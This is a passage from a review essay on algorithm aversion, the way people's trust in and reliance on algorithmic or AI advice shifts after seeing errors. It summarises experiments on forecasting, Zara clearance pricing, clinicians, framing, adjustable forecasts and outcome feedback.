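Gill and colleagues attribute this to self-serving judgement. Players who had trusted themselves treated a draw like a win and kept doing so, while players who had trusted the algorithm treated a draw as a disappointment and were more likely to reject its next recommendation than if they had won. If people interpret draws this way, a long series of mediocre results will make a person who rejects advice more confident in doing so.

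Missing information can't explain the persistence, because players could tell from the opponent's move what every choice would have earned. They used this information after losses. Players who had rejected the advice and lost were less likely to reject it again if the algorithm's move would have won. After a win, players ignored what the other choice would have earned.

The algorithm's advantage was also hard to see. Always following it raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and lowered the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. By a rough calculation, after all 50 rounds about three in ten players would find that their own first choices had, by luck, scored at least as well as the algorithm's, so rejecting its advice would have looked reasonable to them.

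### People who stop seeing the algorithm's results

Outside the laboratory, people who reject an algorithm often don't see how well it performs afterward, so its later successes can't restore their trust. A driver who takes a different route from the one the app suggested doesn't find out how long the app's route would have taken. A parent who gave up on the parenting chatbot after two strange answers would not learn that users found most of its answers useful.

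This can trap even a person who draws the right conclusion from every result. The driver in the earlier example was 80% sure that the app was right on 80% of trips rather than 50%, and the driver's own guesses were right 60% of the time. Even if the app is right on 80% of trips, the driver has about a 9% chance of giving it up at some point after an unlucky run of errors. The driver will eventually see enough successes to return if they can keep checking the app's estimates, but will otherwise stop using it permanently.

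When people see results only from the source they use, the mistake of rejecting a good algorithm lasts longer than the mistake of accepting a poor one. A driver who believes that a poor app is good will keep using it, see its errors and eventually stop.

Over-correction makes the trap worse, because a driver who over-corrects stops using the app after a single miss, and one in five users of a good app will see a miss on their first trip. The driver can get out of the trap by trying the app again on an unimportant trip, where another miss would do little harm. This can be worth doing even when the driver expects their own guess to be slightly better, because the result may change how they make many later trips.

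In most experiments on repeated use, participants see the algorithm's results whether or not they use it. The flood forecasters saw the adviser's forecast and the true water level in every round, and the investors saw a fund's return even when they had not invested in it. These experiments may therefore make recovery look easier than it is in ordinary life, where people who stop using an algorithm may not see its later results. Continued use doesn't guarantee learning either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who weren't shown the correct answers followed a model as readily after four errors as after four correct answers.

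Trust can also recover through other people's experience. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the tally model to teams and tested it on 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one of the drones, chosen at random. They rated their trust in it, told their partner the rating, and then rated the drone that the partner had used. In the model, a person's trust in a drone rises when their partner trusts it more than they do, and it rises more if the person trusts the partner.

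Including the partner's ratings reduced the model's typical error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one, on a trust scale from 0 to 1. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the larger model has extra parameters for each person and Guo and colleagues measured its error on the same data they used to fit it. Still, a driver who gave up on an app might plausibly try it again after a colleague praised it. Hearing about a colleague's bad experiences could also put off people who had never seen the app make a mistake.

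### Clinicians and retail managers

There is very little evidence on how people at work change their reliance after seeing an algorithm's results. Choudhury and colleagues at least studied professionals, recruiting 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each participant saw 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. For each case, they accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust from 1 to 7, and then learned whether the recommendation had been correct. They gained ten points for accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost ten otherwise.

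The AI was right on the first four cases and wrong on the next two. In one version of the study, average trust fell from 5.38 on the fourth case to 3.56 on the fifth. Participants gave the fifth rating before they learned that the advice was wrong, so they must have been responding to the advice itself, which presumably seemed less plausible than the earlier recommendations.

Over all 21 cases, trust fell by about 1.1 points in one version of the study and didn't change in the other, which used different cases and a different order of right and wrong advice. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. When the AI was right again on the seventeenth case in both versions, 53 of the 68 participants (78%) took its advice, compared with about 84% for correct advice overall.

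Choudhury and colleagues didn't design the study to test recovery, and it is hard to say how much recovery would have been sensible. The AI was right on only ten of the 21 cases, so regaining full trust in it would have been a mistake. A better test would give clinicians an AI that is usually right, show them one serious error, and follow their decisions over the next few dozen cases.

Field studies cover decisions that matter more, but they rarely isolate the response to an error. Gill and colleagues describe two that come close. In a study by Liu and colleagues, store managers kept their initial attitudes towards an algorithm even after it had produced good outcomes. In a study by Lin, Kim and Tong, people with diabetes relied more on an algorithm's advice after their own mistakes, but not after the algorithm's errors. In the Rock–Paper–Scissors experiment, by contrast, the accuracy of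 players' early choices had no clear relation to how much advice they later rejected.

The fashion retailer Zara provides much more data, though on a slightly different question. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven clearance sales in which a system recommended price cuts and managers could overrule it. In a pilot, the system had raised clearance revenue by about 6%. Yet in the winter 2010 sale, managers followed its recommendations only 61% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% where franchisees did. They tended to cut prices further than the system recommended, apparently because they wanted to clear the stock, whereas the system was designed to maximise revenue.

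In 2011 Zara began showing managers their revenue so far as a share of the stock's value at full price. This had no clear effect on how often franchise managers followed the system, relative to managers of Zara's own stores. A year later, Zara added each manager's figure for the same week and product group in the previous year. Franchise managers then followed about 9.5 percentage points more of the recommendations, relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

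The new figure may not account for the whole increase. Zara introduced it for every manager at once, so there was no comparison group. The franchise managers who had followed the system least increased their use by 15 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by five. Some of this movement was likely even without the new figure, because managers with an unusually low or high rate in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next.

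Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca say that they did not study whether the system's errors caused managers to deviate from it. The revenue figures would have been a poor guide to those errors, because a manager who overruled the system saw what their own price had earned but could not know what the recommended price would have earned. They could compare the result with last year's figure, but that reflected last year's clothes and demand as well as the quality of the pricing.

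## What softens the reaction, and what that reveals about its cause

Researchers have tried to soften people's reactions to an algorithm's errors by showing them that the algorithm learns, describing it differently, letting them adjust its forecasts, and telling them how its accuracy compares with their own. Each attempt also tests an explanation of why people stop using the algorithm. For example, evidence that it learns should bring people back if they left because they thought it would repeat its mistakes, but should have little effect if they left because they wanted a say in the result.

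An intervention can increase people's reliance on an AI without making their estimates more accurate. Suppose a driver's own guesses are right 60% of the time, and after reading a new description of a navigation app, the driver follows it on 20 more trips out of every 100. On average, the driver will make four more correct estimates if the app is right on 80% of those trips, but two fewer if it is right on 50%.

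### Showing that the algorithm learns

Participants in the 2015 studies thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) ran seven preregistered studies, reported in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, to identify and remedy one cause of the aversion. According to The Living Library, they found that people trusted an algorithm more, and were more inclined to prefer its predictions, after being clearly shown that it could learn from past mistakes.

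Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, found that people who had seen an algorithm err relied on it less, unless it had shown that it could learn. In their online experiment, 452 people made forecasts for a possible bonus and decided how far to rely on an adviser that made errors. The adviser was either a human or an algorithm, and participants saw either none of its earlier performance, performance that showed it learning, or performance that did not. The researchers had expected people who knew nothing of the adviser's performance to favour the algorithm, but these people relied on both kinds of adviser about equally.

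This fits the idea that people hold errors against algorithms because they think algorithms cannot improve. But when an adviser improves, people also have reason to expect its next estimate to be more accurate. Suppose one adviser is off by 12 five times in a row, while another is off by 20, 16, 12, 8 and then 4. Their average errors are the same, but anyone who expects the trend to continue should prefer the second, whatever they believe about algorithms in general.

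A label can separate the two explanations because it leaves the algorithm's record unchanged. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacon, Kausel and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies that added a "learning" label to algorithms. The 1,167 participants had money at stake in financial or healthcare tasks, and the paper reports that people are willing to use algorithms with this label. However, the label doesn't show how accurate the algorithm is now. A fixed formula that is right 80% of the time is more accurate today than a learning system that has improved from 55% to 65%.

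*No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments with 905 participants. People's preference for humans over AI was weaker when both had improved than when both had done consistently good work, in tattoo design as well as in law, logistics and sales. One explanation is that people already assume humans get better with practice, so they learn more from seeing an AI improve. But these experiments measured which source people preferred, and people can prefer humans without having seen the AI make an error.

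### Calling the system "AI" or "algorithmic"

Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, asked people directly whether they expected an error to happen again. In their first study, 286 people predicted the grades of 12 college students with help from a computer system. Half read that the system was an "AI" that learns, and half that it was "algorithmic" and follows fixed rules. Both groups saw the same forecasts. The sixth was off by more than 20%, and the rest were nearly perfect.

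After the error, people rated their confidence in the forecasts at 67 out of 100 for the AI and 57 for the algorithm. Over the next six rounds, confidence rose by about 2.4 points a round for the AI and 1.6 for the algorithm. At the end, people rated a similar error as more likely with the algorithm than with the AI, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale.

The belief that the error would recur explains less than this pattern suggests. Candrian and Scherer tested whether this belief accounted for people's satisfaction with the system, but not whether it accounted for their trust. Their estimates imply that it lowered satisfaction with the algorithm by only about 0.12 points out of seven. People also rated their trust 12 times before they were asked about recurrence, so their trust may have shaped the belief rather than the reverse.

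People could also reasonably infer from the description that the algorithm would repeat its error. A system that follows fixed rules will make the same mistake on the same inputs until somebody changes the rules. People who read the description and became more cautious after an error were using what the researchers had told them.

In a second study, 657 people forecast the prices of either stocks or cryptocurrencies. After the error, people forecasting stocks trusted the system more when it was described as an AI than when it was described as an algorithm (66 against 59). The difference was not clear for cryptocurrencies (68 against 65). Candrian and Scherer conclude that people blame the system less when the task is hard, so describing it as an algorithm no longer puts it at a disadvantage. But the evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the gap for stocks was not significantly larger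 than the gap for cryptocurrencies (p = 0.122).

A third study, with 561 people, tested whether explaining the error would help. Trust was no higher straight after the explanation. In later rounds, trust in the algorithm rose by about 1.7 points a round among people who had read an explanation and 0.9 among those who had not, a difference of about four points over five rounds. The faster rise is what one would expect if the explanation reassured people that the algorithm would not keep making the same mistake, but the result only just reached significance (p = 0.044). The explanation made no clear difference to trust in the AI.

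All three studies varied the name and the description together, so the word "AI" may matter less than the claim that the system learns. They also report trust, not how closely people followed the forecasts. More trust was probably justified here, because the system was nearly perfect in 11 of 12 rounds. But a company could use the same words to win trust for a poor system, and Candrian and Scherer warn against "AI washing", or selling simple rule-based software as AI.

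Differences in wording may explain some of the conflict between earlier experiments. The 2015 studies called the source a "statistical model", Prahl and Van Swol's hospital experiment called it a "computer", and many newer studies call it "AI". Participants may have had different ideas about whether the source could correct itself.

### When the algorithm is the usual choice

People may also judge an algorithm's errors harshly because a human usually does the job. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested this in two studies with 1,199 people in total. In one story, either an admissions officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. In the other, either a human analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. Some participants read that humans normally made these decisions,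 and others read that algorithms did. Participants then recommended either the human or the algorithm for future use.

| Who normally decides | Who made the errors | Still recommended after errors: admissions | Still recommended after errors: loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 55% | 48% |
| Human | Algorithm | 11% | 6% |
| Algorithm | Human | 18% | 7% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 19% | 31% |

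When humans were the usual choice, people forgave an erring human far more readily than an erring algorithm. When algorithms were the usual choice, this difference disappeared in the admissions story and reversed in the loudspeaker story. Most of the change came from people becoming harsher on humans. Making the algorithm the usual choice lowered support for an erring human by 37 points in the admissions story and 41 in the loudspeaker story, while it raised support for an erring algorithm by nine and 25 points.

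Ratings of the errors themselves changed less. People judged the algorithm's errors somewhat more harshly than the human's even when algorithms were the usual choice. On a six-point scale combining seriousness and concern, the gap in the admissions story was 0.78 points when humans were the usual choice and 0.31 points when algorithms were. In the loudspeaker story, it shrank from 0.69 to 0.23.

Tariq and colleagues see this as a bias against whichever option is not the usual one. But participants read that the usual method had been in place for ten years, that 85% of the field used it, and that the system depended on it. Long and wide use is some evidence that a method works, and replacing something essential is disruptive, so participants had practical reasons to keep it after a bad result. They also knew the error rate of only one of the two options, so neither recommendation was clearly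 right or wrong.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

In their follow-up on adjustable forecasts, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how real high-school seniors had scored on a maths test. Participants learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own. Others could adjust the model's forecasts within limits if they chose to use them.

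*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day.

| Study | What people could change | Chose the forecasts when fixed | Chose them when adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | Each forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
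| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 32% | 73% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | Each forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 47% | 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | Each forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 47% | 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | Each forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 47% | 68% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, extra study, model's forecasts | Each forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 46% | 69% |
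| Dietvorst and colleagues, extra study, another person's forecasts | Each forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 21% | 41% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Each forecast, by up to 50 bikes | 51% | 74% |

The size of the limit made almost no difference to how many people chose the adjustable forecasts, and people used only about half or two thirds of the adjustment they were allowed. If they wanted to adjust the forecasts only to make them more accurate, a limit of ten percentiles should have attracted more of them than a limit of two, which can hardly matter when the average error is 17.5. They seem to want some control without needing much of it.

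*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, a working paper that also replicates the effect, found that letting people change an algorithm's results by even a few percent clearly reduced aversion, but letting them influence its design had only a limited effect. Involvement alone doesn't seem to be enough, and people may want to be able to step in when a particular forecast looks wrong.

However, people also want control over forecasts made by other people. In the extra study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the option to adjust forecasts raised use of another person's by 20 points and use of the model's by 23, a negligible difference (p = 0.996). Giving people control can therefore make an algorithm more popular without removing whatever makes them treat it differently from a human.

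Participants also made nearly all the choices in the table before seeing any outcomes, so they knew the forecasts were imperfect but had not seen one fail. The results show that control makes people more willing to start using an imperfect source, but not that it makes them more willing to keep using it after an error.

In Study 3, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to make ten forecasts in one of three ways: using the model alone, adjusting its forecasts by up to ten percentiles, or adjusting them freely. Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. In every group, most chose to combine the model with their own judgement, and only 11 to 19% chose to rely entirely on themselves.

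By contrast, 77% of the people who saw both forecasters in the first 2015 study bet on themselves when they had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's. Some of them may have been willing to use the model as one source among others, but not to rely on it alone. The comparison is loose because people in Study 3 learned only their average error, not how far off any single forecast had been.

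People who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were also more likely to choose it without adjustments in the second than people who had used the model alone (30% against 12%). Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that adjusting the model raised people's opinion of it relative to themselves. But only the people who could adjust the model had received feedback on their own judgement, which may have shown them how hard the task was.

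Letting people adjust the model improved accuracy mainly because fewer people relied only on their own forecasts. In the second round of Study 3, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who used only their own forecasts, 20.3 for those who adjusted the model freely, 17.9 for those who adjusted it within limits, and 18.2 for those who used it unchanged. The difference between the last two groups was not significant. If these errors applied to everyone in Study 1, raising the share who chose the model from 32% to 76% would have cut the average error from about 22.5 to 19.5.

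The bike-rental results are similar. Being able to adjust the model improved people's forecasts, but on average they were still less accurate than the model's own. The average error was 128 bikes when people could not adjust the model, 110 when they could adjust it within limits and 100 when they could adjust it freely, compared with about 80 for the model alone. However, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions.

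Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would use the model more if they understood it. Half of the participants saw charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors each affected its predictions. Among those who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% chose it after seeing the charts and 60% chose it without them, not a significant difference. The data are compatible with anything from an 11-point drop to an 18-point rise, so the charts probably mattered less than control, but they may have helped a little. Participants saw no outcomes before choosing, so the study doesn't show whether understanding a model makes people more forgiving when it errs.

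### Comparing accuracy over many cases

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether the person or the algorithm should make the next decision. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, had people judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. During training, people were right on about 95% of the easy displays and 53% of the hard ones. If the person and the algorithm make errors independently, then on a single hard display there is a 33% chance that only the algorithm is right, a 16% chance that only the person is, and a 51% chance that both are right or both are wrong.

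Someone who learns only that the algorithm was wrong about one display cannot tell whether they would have done better. A summary of 40 hard displays is much more informative, because the person would do better than the algorithm in less than 5% of such summaries. It also shows people their own errors next to the algorithm's.

But a summary can mislead people if it combines cases that they should treat differently. In this task, relying on the algorithm more was not always an improvement:

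| Strategy | Right on easy displays | Right on hard displays | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the algorithm | 95% | 53% | 74% |
| Always follow the algorithm | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follow it only on hard displays | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

A person who saw only the overall accuracy figures, 74% for themselves and 70% for the algorithm, would conclude that they should ignore the algorithm. They would need separate figures for easy and hard displays to find the best strategy.

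In Experiment 2, 162 students could request the algorithm's recommendation on any display, but had to wait one second for it. They knew it was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard displays. They asked for help on 8% of the easy displays and 30 to 40% of the hard ones, so they relied on it selectively but less than they should have. Students who had practised on hard displays asked for help on hard displays more often (40%) than those who had practised only on easy ones (30%), perhaps because they had found out how badly they did alone.

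Some students also saw a summary of their own accuracy on easy and hard displays after every 80 displays. Over the whole experiment, the summaries had no clear effect on how often students asked for help (p = 0.62). Among students who had practised only on easy displays, those who saw the summaries asked for help less often than those who did not (15% against 24%). Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used the summaries to track their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

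In Experiment 3, every summary showed the algorithm's accuracy beside the person's. About half of the 65 students also got a hint that they could do better by using the algorithm for the hard displays. Students with the hint asked for help on 56% of the hard displays and 17% of the easy ones, compared with 47% and 11% for students without it. These differences were not significant, and both groups were right about 79% of the time overall. Students with the hint did slightly better on hard displays (65% against 63%) and slightly worse on easy ones (92% against 95%).

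Every student in Experiment 3 saw the combined summary, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the comparison. Students without the hint asked for help on hard displays somewhat more often than similarly trained students in Experiment 2, but the researchers had also changed how they paid participants. Comparing accuracy over many cases is a sensible way to correct a misreading of single errors, but these experiments give little evidence that it works.

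Liang and colleagues looked at 73 students who had requested help with at least one easy display near the start, where they could usually see for themselves whether the algorithm was wrong. Students who saw it make more of these early mistakes did not clearly ask for less help with hard displays later. They may not have expected perfection because they had been told in advance that the algorithm would be wrong 30% of the time. But many of them had seen only a few recommendations, and every group was given the accuracy figure, so this explanation remains untested.

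Telling people how accurate a source is doesn't always persuade them to use it. Liang and colleagues note that most participants in the 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues departed from the rule, although some had read that people who tried to beat it usually did much worse.

### Whether feedback makes people with AI more accurate

Learning the outcomes could change how much a person relies on an AI without improving their decisions. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked at accuracy rather than reliance. They reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Participants had received outcome feedback in 98 of the studies' 370 comparisons, and those 98 came from ten studies.

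"Synergy" here means how much better a person and an AI perform together than the better of the two performs alone. If a person is right 60% of the time alone, the AI 80%, and the two together 77%, the AI has helped the person a great deal, but synergy is negative because the pair does worse than the AI alone. The table gives synergy in standard deviations, with the range of plausible values in brackets.

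| Studies | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Overall, the results lean towards feedback helping, but they are also compatible with no difference. The contrast is clearer where the AI gave explanations. People who saw explanations but no outcomes did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, possibly because convincing explanations led them to accept wrong answers they could not check. People who also saw outcomes may have learned which explanations to believe. But only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and without explanations there was no sign that feedback mattered.

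None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Researchers can give immediate feedback only on tasks with a known answer, and such tasks may also make it easier for people and AI to work well together. Berger, Burton and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But only ten studies gave feedback, so they could not rule out every other difference between the studies as an explanation.

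Most of the studies also reported only average accuracy over a whole session, which mixes decisions from before and after people had a chance to learn. In three studies with data on each decision, people came to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

Professor de Véricourt suggests in a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that people may wrongly override machines even when they don't mistrust them, because they learn only from whether the machine's predictions were correct. A doctor who knows that an AI is right in 80% of cases still doesn't know whether their own corrections do more good than harm. To find out, they would need to compare what the AI recommended with the outcomes in the cases where they overruled it.

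The third experiment by Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random, and feedback made students' reliance match the language model's record much more closely. But on the last question, the model's output supported a wrong answer in every group, so among students who had received feedback, those with the best reason to trust the model were misled most often.
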